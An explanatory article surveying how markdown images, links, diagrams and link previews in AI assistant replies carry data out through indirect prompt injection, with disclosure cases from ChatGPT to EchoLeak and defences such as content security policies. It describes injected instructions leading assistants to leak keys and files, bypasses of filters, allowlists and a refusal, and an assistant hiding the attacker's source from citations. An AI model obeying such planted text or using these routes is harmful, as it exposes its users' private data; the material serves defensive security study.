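# Links, images and citations in AI assistant replies as routes for data theft and phishing

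## How a reply can send data out or mislead its reader

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot produces plain text, but its user usually sees a formatted page with headings, links, pictures and citation marks that link to sources. Rendering, the step that turns the text into the page, includes loading any images the text refers to. Each image, link and citation has a web address. The address can contain words as well as a destination, so it can carry private material out of a conversation. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. An address can also take a trusting reader to a criminal's site.

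### From text to a web request

In most chat applications the model writes in markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting that John Gruber published in 2004. A markdown link has its visible words in square brackets, followed by the address in parentheses. An exclamation mark in front makes it an image instead. The application converts the markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, which the browser displays. Citations are normally links too, with the source's name or number as the visible words.

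A link does nothing until someone follows it, but browsers fetch images automatically. The reply contains only the image's address, so the browser has to fetch the image from there to display it. Browsers do this on every web page without asking anyone to approve it.

The usual name for a web address is URL. MDN's *What is a URL?*, an article in a reference work for web developers, takes one apart, and a made-up example shows the pieces:

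`https://pictures.example/cats/tabby.png?note=hello#top`

This address leads nowhere, because internet standards reserve names ending in ".example" for illustrations. The scheme, "https", is the method of transfer. The domain, "pictures.example", identifies the server, and the path, "/cats/tabby.png", points to something on that server. The parameter after the question mark, "note=hello", gives the server extra information. The anchor after the hash sign marks a place within the page or file. The browser sends the full path and parameters to the server, but never the anchor.

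Whoever runs the server in the example learns that somebody asked for a picture of a tabby and attached the word "hello". If the word had been a customer's name or the title of a confidential document, they would have learned that instead. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) uses a similar dummy address to explain the danger and adds that websites commonly record the URLs that visitors request. The picture doesn't need to exist, because the server receives the request before it responds that it has no such file.

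RFC 9110, the 2022 standard for web requests (reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*), describes addresses as "intended to be shared, not secured". It warns against putting sensitive information in them, because many servers and browsers log or display addresses where third parties may see them. Web designers can follow that advice when they decide what their addresses will contain, but a language model composes addresses as it writes a reply, when the user's emails or files may be in its context.

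### Who sends the request

Several parties can make the request, and which one does determines whether the user has a chance to prevent it. A zero-click leak requires only ordinary use of the assistant, while a one-click leak also requires the user to follow a link.

- The user's browser makes the request when it renders an image. As Microsoft (2025) points out in an account of its defences, the data then leaves without any user interaction, so this is zero-click.
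- A server may fetch the image or page on the browser's behalf. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, describes a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot in which Microsoft's own servers carried the request to the outsider. This is zero-click as well.
- A messaging application may build a link preview, the title and picture it fetches automatically when a link appears in a message. The fetch is zero-click.
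- The assistant may have a tool for opening web pages. If the model calls that tool with an address that contains private data, the leak is zero-click, and the user may see nothing of it.
- A person may click the link. Only here does the leak wait for a decision by the user.

Whether a link in a reply needs a click to send data out depends on the application that shows it. PromptArmor, a company that tests AI products for such weaknesses, observes in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that a link preview sends the same type of request as a click. A link that is one-click where it is only displayed is therefore zero-click in an application that previews it. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run through the messaging service Telegram, was exposed under Telegram's default configuration, though a setting turns the previews off. The developer Simon Willison (2024)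 had described the same risk for Slack, where previews are called unfurling, and passed on a way for applications that post messages there to opt out.

Writers use the label "zero-click" inconsistently. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the Copilot leak that McHugh describes, calls that leak the first real-world zero-click exploit of its kind in a production system. But in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger uses "zero-click" for a ChatGPT leak that he reported to OpenAI in early 2023. That earlier leak also meets the definition above.

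### Indirect prompt injection

An ordinary user has no reason to ask for an address with private data in it. The instruction comes from an attacker, who hides it in content the assistant reads, such as an email or web page, and the assistant follows it as if its user had given it. This is called indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction in.

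Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a web page. The application combines the page's text with the user's request and sends both to the model. If the page contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may act on it. The text can come from anywhere an attacker can write, such as an email, a shared document or the output of a tool. It needs no special file format, and the attacker can make it invisible to human readers. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as having three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that acts for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to direct the agent, but its text gains influence once it is in the agent's input.

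Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as if it were a command. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake and colleagues, then described the indirect form, with demonstrations that included a web page comment that visitors could not see but a model would read. According to McHugh, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same cure. Programmers stopped SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whoever wrote it. The centre prefers the term "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with real powers that an outsider can trick it into misusing, and it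 holds that some of the risk may never go away.

The attacks have also become less crude. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early injections could be as simple as a direct order written into a Wikipedia article, and that newer models are less vulnerable to these. The most effective attacks now resemble the social engineering used to deceive people, such as a plausible business email with a request that seems to be part of the reader's own work. OpenAI concludes that recognising such a message is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

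Anyone who gives a model a document wants it to affect the answer, so that influence is not in itself a security failure. Microsoft therefore counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaking data or causing an action the user did not intend.

### Conditions for a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a widely used account of how an assistant can leak data. This kind of leak requires three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can turn an assistant that has all three against its user.

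An assistant that summarises email has the first two capabilities by default, because the inbox is private and anybody can write to it. It can have the third even if it can neither send messages nor browse, because Willison counts loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click, as external communication. A chat window that renders markdown therefore provides the third capability, and a developer who thinks of rendering as a matter of appearance can add it without noticing.

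OpenAI uses two terms from older security engineering, source and sink. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool are all sinks. Of Willison's three conditions, untrusted content corresponds to the source and external communication to the sink. The third, private data, has no counterpart in OpenAI's scheme, so the scheme also covers attacks in which nothing confidential is at stake and the attacker only wants the assistant to do or show something harmful. Willison's conditions describe only theft, but they give developers a more definite checklist for it.

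Willison and OpenAI agree more about remedies than their tone suggests. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect most injections, because catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities at once. OpenAI also says that filters in front of an agent usually miss fully developed attacks, and wants systems that limit the damage a successful deception can do. Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, such as classifiers that look for injections, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model writes. Nobody has a deterministic way to detect injections, but blocking a particular route for sending data out is more manageable, which is why so much of the engineering concerns images and links.

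### Three harms

Both accounts were written to explain how data leaks out. The attacker wants something the assistant can read, and uses a web address to carry it. If the browser loads that address as an image, the user may never know that data was sent.

With a lure, the attacker wants the reader to visit a page, typically a phishing page that imitates a familiar site and asks for a password. The address need not contain any private data, so even an assistant with no access to private files can display it. The setting helps the attacker because the link arrives in a trusted tool's answer to the reader's own question. Microsoft describes a stronger version, in which the attacker tricks an assistant that can send email into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. Those messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

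An invented address is a web address, package name or reference that a model produces although it doesn't exist. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name, so a wrong name can matter as much as a wrong link. Usually the reader gets an error message and loses a little time, but someone can later register the invented name and put hostile material there. Neither Willison's conditions nor OpenAI's pair fits the first step, when the model invents the name, because no attacker is involved yet and no outside content caused the error.

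A defence that stops a reply from sending data out may not stop it from misleading its reader. For example, an application that doesn't load images closes a route that can leak data without a click, but it leaves phishing links clickable. OpenAI's exact-URL check lets an agent load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that address in public. The check is meant to prevent leaks of data hidden in addresses, and OpenAI states that it does not guarantee that the page is trustworthy.

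### Content security policies and allowlists

Web pages can already limit what they load with a content security policy, which gives the browser a list of the domains from which it may load images and other resources. web.dev's *Content security policy* describes a rule specifically for images. If the model writes an image address on a domain outside the list, the browser does not send the request. Rehberger recalls on Embrace The Red that Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023, after he sent a report, to stop its Bing Chat assistant from loading images in general. The policy is one form of domain allowlist, a rule that permits requests or links only to named domains. An application can also apply an allowlist itself, before it renders the reply or before its agent opens a page.

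The protection then depends on which hosts are on the allowlist. In *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current working draft from the web standards body W3C, an entry that names only a host covers every resource on that host. A large domain may run a relay, a service that forwards requests to addresses outside the allowlist. OpenAI gives redirects as the familiar example, where a link to a trusted site forwards the visitor elsewhere. A very short list also has a drawback, because it causes frequent warnings, which teach people to click through them. A content security policy also restricts only the browser that displays the page, not a preview service or server-side tool that makes its own requests.

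The designers of Content Security Policy (CSP) did not clearly intend it to prevent data leaks. *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) reported an "unsettling discord" among security specialists over whether it was meant to do so, and found protections that rested on mistaken assumptions about it. The W3C draft of 2026 still does not list preventing leaks among the policy's goals, which concern injected content, hostile embedding and excess privileges. The draft describes the policy as an additional layer, "not intended as a first line of defense".

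### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of what the public knows about these leaks comes from disclosure reports, in which a researcher demonstrates a weakness, tells the vendor and later publishes. Such a report shows that a leak was possible in a certain product at a certain time, but not how often the attack would work or whether anyone else ever used it. Success may depend on what the user asks. OpenAI says that one attack reported in 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing, with one particular request from the user. Researchers rarely report failed attempts, so the number of reports doesn't measure how vulnerable products are overall.

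The reports also go out of date quickly. Willison lists seventeen cases from April 2023 to June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, though in some of them the data left by routes other than images and links. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases in his main list, usually by blocking the route the data had taken, so readers today can seldom repeat the demonstrations and have to rely on the researcher's account and the vendor's response. Some fixes took longer. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger recalls "little traction or appetite" at OpenAI for fixing the 2023 leak, and dates the company's first mitigations to December of that year.

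Real-world cases can show whether attackers use these methods, which demonstrations cannot, but they are a poor guide to frequency. The victim of a zero-click leak has little sign of it, and the clearest record is in the attacker's server logs. Vendors see more, but publish little of it in a form that others can check. OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because of trained refusal, a model's learned tendency not to follow injected instructions. It gives no count of attempts or failures, and its claim leaves out attacks it didn't notice.

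Invented addresses can be counted as a share of all requests made to a model. This makes their rates the easiest evidence to compare, provided the reader keeps in mind which models and questions were tested. A rate measured on older models may not hold for current ones. The rate also doesn't measure harm, which occurs only if someone takes over an invented name and a user then relies on it.

Engineering documents are the best evidence of what a safeguard is for and what its builders knowingly left out, but the design they describe may not be in use everywhere. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that, in his experience, a company can have a good mitigation that some of its developers do not know about or have not adopted.

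Controlled experiments come closest to measuring how well a defence works, because the experimenter can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their aim, and this rate depends heavily on how the experimenters define that aim. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) plants markdown in material that a research agent reads, then inspects the report the agent writes. If the planted link appears but the agent has not filled in the user's details, the attack scores half a point. Another team might count the same report as a failed attack, since no data would leave, or as a fully successful one, since the agent did reproduce the link. A test that examines only the text the model writes also cannot show whether data would actually leave, because that depends on the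 application that renders the text.

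## Disclosure reports in which nothing restricted the image or link

In early 2023, ChatGPT loaded images from any address that appeared in its replies. The software engineer Roman Samoilenko found that an outsider could use this to read parts of a conversation, and Willison (2023) drew attention to his findings on 14 April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. The hostile instruction was in text that the user copied from a web page and pasted into the chat. It made ChatGPT add a single-pixel image to its answer. When the user's browser loaded the image, the request sent part of the conversation to whoever ran the image's server.

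In a report of the same title, Samoilenko acknowledged the attack's limits. He could easily obtain the user's earlier prompts, or code that ChatGPT had just corrected, but he found it "very difficult" to extract passwords or API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services. ChatGPT's answers vary, so an instruction that had worked once could fail the next time, and users might notice the attack if the reply appeared slowly on the screen. Samoilenko thought he had combined "a set of tricks" rather than exploited a vulnerability, and he held users responsible for checking what they paste, but he still advised OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from replying with images.

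### How Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Rehberger found the same weakness independently. In his post *ChatGPT Plugins*, he dates Samoilenko's discovery to the end of March 2023 and his own to a few days later. He reported the weakness in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April, in ChatGPT to OpenAI on 9 April and in Claude to Anthropic on 12 July. In all three products, the user's browser made the request without anyone clicking anything.

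Bing Chat could read the web page the user had open, so a comment or advertisement on that page could carry the instruction, and the leak could include anything else on the page as well as the conversation. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June, 68 days after his report, that it had fixed the problem. He later recalled the content security policy as dating from May, so Microsoft may have introduced it some weeks before telling him. The policy let images load from only four Bing domains, which Bing Chat still needed for the pictures it created on request. Rehberger could read the policy because websites send theirs to every visitor's browser, but he did not know whether Microsoft had changed anything else.

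Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes a case in which an instruction inside a file the user uploaded could make Claude leak earlier messages from the conversation through an image. Anthropic took two weeks to fix this. Claude now loaded such images only after the user clicked "Show Image", though clicking still sent the request. Rehberger thought the fix imperfect but accepted that it stopped the automatic leak.

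Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* records OpenAI's initial decision on the April report as "won't fix". Rehberger kept demonstrating the leak, and by his account the risk grew as OpenAI added plugins, web browsing and custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could publish. A mitigation appeared only in December, more than eight months after the report. The day before he noticed the mitigation, he had used the leak in a live demonstration to send a volunteer's conversation to his server.

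Unlike Microsoft's policy, the new check worked by having the ChatGPT web page check with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* lists several gaps. OpenAI did not publish its criteria, and ChatGPT still loaded some images from unfamiliar domains. Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own server. Nine passed, and he could not tell how they differed from the rest. Small amounts of data could therefore still leak, though slowly and with more risk of discovery. The check also ran in the web page, so OpenAI had to build it into every other version of ChatGPT separately. The iPhone app did not have it at the time, and Rehberger assumed that the Android app did not either.

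Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called OpenAI's solution "half-baked" and found it odd that the company had not blocked images from outside domains. OpenAI evidently wanted to keep some outside images, and its later exact-URL check has the same aim but uses a published rule. Microsoft blocked nearly all outside images with a restriction that outsiders could inspect. Anthropic still allowed outside images but made users request each one.

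### The same flaw in newer products

Each of these fixes protected only one product. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes how Microsoft had to fix the same flaw again in Azure AI Playground, where developers try out models. Then, in February 2024, Rehberger found it in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant in the code editor Visual Studio Code made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. A comment in a source code file could make the assistant send out names and codes from the conversation. GitHub confirmed the bug after ten days and said it was already tracking it internally, but did not confirm a fix until June.

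Accounts of the GitHub Copilot Chat fix differ. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Rehberger writes that the assistant no longer seems to render markdown images at all. Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, describes a narrower change that blocks images from untrusted domains. Rehberger later wrote that Copilot and the editor use a list of trusted domains, which supports Willison's version, at least for later releases. Willison also lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples of the same flaw.

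The flaw is more serious in coding assistants because many of them can open files. In an ordinary chat, the attacker can take only what the conversation already contains, but an attacker can first make a coding assistant read a file the user never mentioned. Several researchers demonstrated this with a file named ".env", where developers commonly keep passwords and API keys.

Rehberger described two such assistants in 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* and *Cline*. The security firm VerSprite described two more, in *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* and *Another Day, Another Leak*, which concerns CodeGPT. The table lists these with related cases in code editors and coding tools. In every row, the application requested the image as it displayed the reply, without the user clicking a link.

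| Product | Reported | Data within reach | Vendor's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | Names and codes from the conversation | Stopped loading images, or at least those from untrusted domains | 108 days |
| Cline | 29 May 2025 | Conversation, ".env" file | No assessment of the report | Unfixed after more than 90 days |
| Amp | 14 June 2025 | Conversation, ".env" file | Fixed | Short, exact date unpublished |
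| Cursor (diagrams) | 30 June 2025 | API keys, stored facts about the user | Fixed in version 1.3, with further gaps closed in version 1.7 | 29 days to the first release |
| Continue | 20 August 2025 | Conversation, ".env" file | Asks before loading outside images and restricts access to certain files | 1 day |
| CodeGPT | 21 August 2025 | Conversation, ".env" file | No reply | Unfixed at publication |
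| Eclipse Theia | Before version 1.71.0 | Project files, conversation | Turns AI features off in untrusted folders | Unpublished |
| Codex desktop app for macOS | Public record of 6 July 2026 | API keys, source code, data from connected tools | Fixed in version 26.527.31326 | Unpublished |

The delays depended more on whether anyone was reading the reports than on how hard the flaws were to fix. VerSprite reported nearly the same flaw to the developers of Continue and CodeGPT within a day of each other. Continue's developers acknowledged the report and released a fix the next day. VerSprite got no answer from CodeGPT's developers by email or through the administrators of their Discord server, and a new version six days later still leaked data. Cline's developers had a dedicated channel for security reports, but apparently nobody was checking it. After 35 days without a reply, Rehberger opened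 a public ticket to point this out. The developers closed the ticket the same day but still did not discuss the vulnerability with him. He published after more than 90 days, without the core of his demonstration, because Cline's users were still exposed.

An attacker may not have to invent much. Rehberger had written his demonstration for an earlier purpose, and it "happened to just work" on Amp too. When he went on to the secrets file, the model behind Amp refused to read and leak sensitive information. He found a way around the refusal, so Amp's makers could not have relied on trained refusal alone.

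CodeGPT could contact an outsider by loading images. A developer could easily have missed this, because CodeGPT had no built-in tool for fetching web pages.

Permission prompts gave only partial protection. Cline can require approval before it reads a file, and Rehberger recommended this setting, but he warned that it does not protect secrets already in the conversation. Continue, by default, required approval before it opened a web page, so VerSprite classed an attack from a web page as one-click. But the user approved only reading the page, and no second prompt appeared before the data was sent. When the attacker's instruction was in a file in the user's own project, there was no prompt.

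The developers of Theia, a code editor from the Eclipse Foundation, chose to limit where instructions could come from. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Data Exfiltration via Markdown Image Rendering in AI Chat*, the new version disables AI features in any project folder that the user has not marked as trusted, which "mitigates the documented attack chain". However, a user can trust a folder without having read everything in it, and if it contains a hostile file, this fix is weaker than an image restriction.

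Researchers also found the flaw in tools for building or hosting chatbots, where one omission can affect many applications. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend* (veganmosfet, 2025) examines Dify, a platform for building chatbots that draw on the builder's own documents. Dify applied no content security policy to images by default, so its chatbots loaded images from any domain, which could expose secrets from the chat history. PromptArmor found that HuggingFace Chat, a chat service for many different models, would let the user's browser send out revenue and cost figures from an uploaded file. It recommended the two remedies that Microsoft and Anthropic had adopted in 2023, a strict content security policy or a confirmation before each outside image loads. It added that the confirmation should display the full address, so that the user has some chance of noticing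 what it contains.

### Diagrams as another way to load an image

Many assistants can also draw diagrams, often using Mermaid, a notation for describing boxes and arrows in a few lines of text, which the application then draws. A Mermaid diagram can contain an image, so a developer who has restricted markdown images may still have left another way to load one.

In Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, Rehberger demonstrated this in Cursor, an AI code editor. He obtained API keys from a configuration file in one test and the editor's stored "memories" of its user in another. He noted that the diagram appears all at once, so the user doesn't see a suspiciously long address build up on the screen, as can happen with ordinary images. Cursor's developers resolved the report within a week and shipped the change about three weeks later. MITRE's *Cursor* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software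 vulnerabilities, records that further ways around this first fix were later found and that version 1.7 closed them.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a related weakness that required a click. The researcher Adam Logue used a hostile spreadsheet to make Copilot fetch the user's recent emails and draw a diagram that looked like a login button. The button's address contained the emails, so clicking it made the user's browser send them. Red Hot Cyber reports that Microsoft initially had trouble reproducing the problem but fixed it by September 2025. According to daily.dev, the fix stopped users from interacting with dynamic content in these diagrams. Logue received no reward because the product was outside Microsoft's bounty programme at the time.

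### Outside the chat window

OpenAI's partial fix of December 2023 left the iPhone app exposed because each version of ChatGPT displays replies with its own code. In July 2026, more than three years after Rehberger's first report to the company, OpenAI itself registered the flaw in another application, the macOS desktop app for its coding agent, Codex. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), the app loaded remote images from the model's replies. A hostile instruction could come from a connected tool and leak anything the Codex session had access to. Rapid7 lists no known exploitation in the wild, and OffSeq had no evidence of any in November 2026.

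Developers who build assistants on OpenAI's models can review users' past conversations in a log viewer on OpenAI's website. In late 2025, that viewer rendered markdown images from any domain. In *OpenAI API Logs*, PromptArmor built a mock application of the kind that banks use to check a customer's identity. One of the application's data sources contained a hostile instruction from the web. A second model, which screened the replies, blocked the resulting reply, so the application never displayed the image.

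The block then gave the developer a reason to look at the conversation. When the developer opened it in the log viewer, their browser loaded the image and sent out the customer's passport details and financial information. Other defences could have the same result. PromptArmor shows an answer from the search assistant Perplexity after its software had removed a hostile image. The remaining reply was odd and empty, and a user might well give it a thumbs-down, which would flag it for review. The application's developers had assumed that a reply is harmless once their software refuses to display it. OpenAI's screens for previewing new assistants had the same weakness, as did a starter application it gave developers.

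PromptArmor reported the log viewer on 17 November 2025 and answered questions about it for the next nine days. The report was closed as not applicable on 4 December. OpenAI had not seen it, because an outside company, Bugcrowd, sorts such reports for it. OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability only after PromptArmor published its findings. On 22 January 2026, 66 days after the first report, OpenAI reopened the case and indicated that a fix was under way.

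An assistant that can send messages creates another place where images can load. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a company's email, files and Teams chats with the user's own permissions. Microsoft states in its documentation that the agent asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent sent messages addressed to the user without approval, and that the user had no setting to change this. These messages could leak data without leaving the user's account, because they could contain outside images that were requested when the user opened the message in Teams or Outlook. Willison (2026) brought the finding to wider notice on 26 May in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

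Copilot Cowork can obtain download links for the user's files that work for anyone who has them, so an attacker who received the links could download whole documents, which are more valuable than a snippet of conversation. The instruction came in a "skill", a file that teaches the agent how to do a task. Users often find these files online. PromptArmor's attack succeeded in all five trials, a small number, but the wording of the user's request made no difference as long as the agent used the skill. Selecting a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not prevent the attack. With it, the agent searched more thoroughly and sent out links to more documents than it did when Microsoft's software chose between models.

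The product was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its report. PromptArmor considered the problem a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug, and wrote mainly to tell customers about the risk they were accepting. It advised administrators to reduce what each user can access and to block downloads of sensitive files, but blocking downloads means people can view those files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel.

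### Links that need a click

In August 2024 PromptArmor described a leak from Slack AI, which answers questions by searching a workplace's Slack messages. In the demonstration, a user had stored an API key in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace posted an instruction in a public channel that nobody else had joined. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and replied with a false error message and a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker. PromptArmor said an attacker could obtain anything in a private channel this way, without knowing in advance what was there.

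Slack AI's citations did not reliably show which messages had contributed to an answer. It should cite every such message, but in this test it cited only the user's private channel. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* argues that this makes the attack very hard to trace, especially because the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In another test, with a link that carried no private data, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel.

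PromptArmor told Slack on 14 August. Five days later Slack judged the evidence insufficient because the information in the video came from a public channel, and public channels are designed to be searchable by every member of a workspace. Slack did not address the main claim, that a message in a public channel could draw data out of a private one. PromptArmor published on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific", since the attacker needed an existing account in the workspace, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain what the patch changed.

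The account requirement limited the attack to insiders. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files too. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could now carry out the attack by planting an instruction in a document that an employee would later upload, but it had finished testing before the change and did not try this.

### Link previews

The Slack AI demonstration depended on persuading somebody to click. In the same week, Willison passed on Rehberger's warning about Slack's link previews, which concerned chatbots that outside developers connect to Slack. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explains that Slack by default previewed links in any message that a user or a connected application posted. Rehberger posted a link to his own server and found in the log that Slack's preview program had requested it from Slack's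 servers before anyone clicked.

Slack's previews were working as intended, so there was no fix to wait for from Slack, and each developer had to opt out of them. Developers who did not know about the risk had no reason to opt out, and users could not tell from the conversation whether the chatbot's developer had done so.

The default was still a problem in 2026, when PromptArmor reported on OpenClaw on Telegram. Whatever the agent knew about its user was at risk, and PromptArmor's test log shows a name and an API key. PromptArmor set up a public test page where people can try any pairing of agent and messaging application and see what data arrives when a link is previewed. Testing the pair makes sense because neither product is unsafe by itself. The agent only writes a link, and the messaging application treats it like a link from a friend. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to let developers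 control previews for individual chats or channels, and it wants developers to use that control.

### Whether a one-click leak counts as a vulnerability

Vendors have fixed most of the zero-click leaks that researchers reported to them. They disagree more about leaks that need a click. Google's Gemini assistant does not render images from outside addresses, but in October 2025 the security company Checkmarx reported to Google that an ordinary link in a reply could carry private data instead. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", explaining that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug.

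Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* calls this answer acceptable if Google warns users, because the decision leaves them to manage the risk. Google does remove links that its Safe Browsing service has already flagged as malicious. That reduces phishing in general, but an attacker can register a new domain that the service hasn't flagged.

Checkmarx showed that Microsoft's Copilot Chat could use an image to send an API key out of a developer's working environment without a click, even though the image never appeared on screen. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. It objected that the attack needed several actions that users do not take by default, that it did not work reliably across environments, and that the product displays warnings. It also cited the principle that users review and trust the code they choose to run. Checkmarx predicted that Microsoft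 would not fix the one-click version either, but Microsoft's record is mixed. Only weeks earlier, it had fixed Logue's diagram attack, which leaked data only after a click.

GitHub had earlier used the argument from trust to decline a 2025 report about Copilot Chat. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub believed that Workspace Trust, the editor's feature for marking folders as safe, should cover the problem. The Eclipse Foundation, by contrast, publicly recorded a vulnerability in Theia and fixed it by adding the same kind of feature.

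The label a vendor gives a report is also a poor guide to what the vendor will do. Willison says Google marked a report about its coding tool Antigravity as intended behaviour in November 2025. But Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft through injected instructions as a known issue that the company was working to fix, which made further reports ineligible for a reward. Elsewhere, the need for a user to click affects only the severity score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) covers a leak that Microsoft fixed but rated 6.5 out of 10, citing the need for user interaction. The security company Varonis called it critical. The click opened the assistant rather than a link in its reply.

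Google has a practical argument, because an assistant that answers from the web has to link to sites its makers have never heard of, and blocking all such links would make it much less useful. It is also reasonable to score these leaks as less severe, since the user has a chance to stop before clicking. Treating the click as consent is harder to justify. In PromptArmor's Slack demonstration, the user would have thought they were only logging in again, because the link's visible text gave no hint that clicking would send an API key to a stranger. Link previews also mean that an assistant's maker cannot be sure a click will be necessary.

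## Disclosure reports in which a restriction was in place and data still left

By the start of 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had most of the protections that the products described so far lacked. It screened incoming text for injected instructions, removed outside links from its replies and let the browser load images only from listed domains. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs still found that a single email could make Copilot send out confidential data. Cases like this are the main evidence on domain allowlists, content security policies and output filters, because each bypass shows which assumption behind the restriction was wrong.

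### EchoLeak, layer by layer

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an organisation's own material, including mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when it searches for material to answer a question. Aim Labs used this to make Copilot leak data, and named the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account, and the case study *EchoLeak* matches each step with the defence it got past.

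The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs did not need to predict the question, because one long email could match questions on many workplace subjects.

Copilot's first protection was a classifier meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model. It missed the Aim Labs email, which read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers this kind of detection inherently difficult, though not hopeless. Injections can be on any subject and in any tone or language, and the good collections of real injections that developers need to train a classifier are scarce.

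Copilot's next protection was a filter that removed links to outside sites from a reply before the employee saw them. Markdown has more than one notation for a link, and Microsoft's filter did not recognise all of them. Aim Labs had Copilot use one that the filter missed, so data could leak if the employee clicked the link. The filter also missed the same alternative notations for images, so an image address containing confidential data could reach the employee's browser too.

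The browser then refused to load the image, because the content security policy did not list Aim Labs' server. The policy had 29 distinct entries, compared with the four Microsoft had used to close Bing Chat's leak in 2023. Nearly all of the 29 belonged to Microsoft's own services, and several covered every subdomain of a large domain. Aim Labs searched these services for one that would forward a request.

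SharePoint, which hosts companies' internal websites, would fetch outside content to embed in a page. But the employee first had to connect to their SharePoint account and accept an invitation to a site the attacker controlled, so the attack depended on the employee doing something unusual. Aim Labs then found a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web content without requiring these steps. The policy allowed the employee's browser to request the image from Teams. A Microsoft server then sent a request to the attacker's address, which contained the data. The policy restricts only the browser, so it could not stop this second request.

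Copilot normally names the emails and files behind an answer, so an employee might also have spotted the attack by noticing an unfamiliar email among them. But the attacker's email asked its recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. According to *EchoLeak*, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. The attack could have sent out anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the company's files.

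Ravia traces these failures to one fault, which Aim Labs calls an LLM scope violation: an instruction from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data that the source has no right to. The classifier checked whether a text looked like an attack, and the link filter and the content security policy checked where an address led. None of them checked whether an outsider's email should affect what Copilot did with internal files. Aim Labs recommends protections that look for such violations. It had developed some itself, so it had a commercial interest in the diagnosis.

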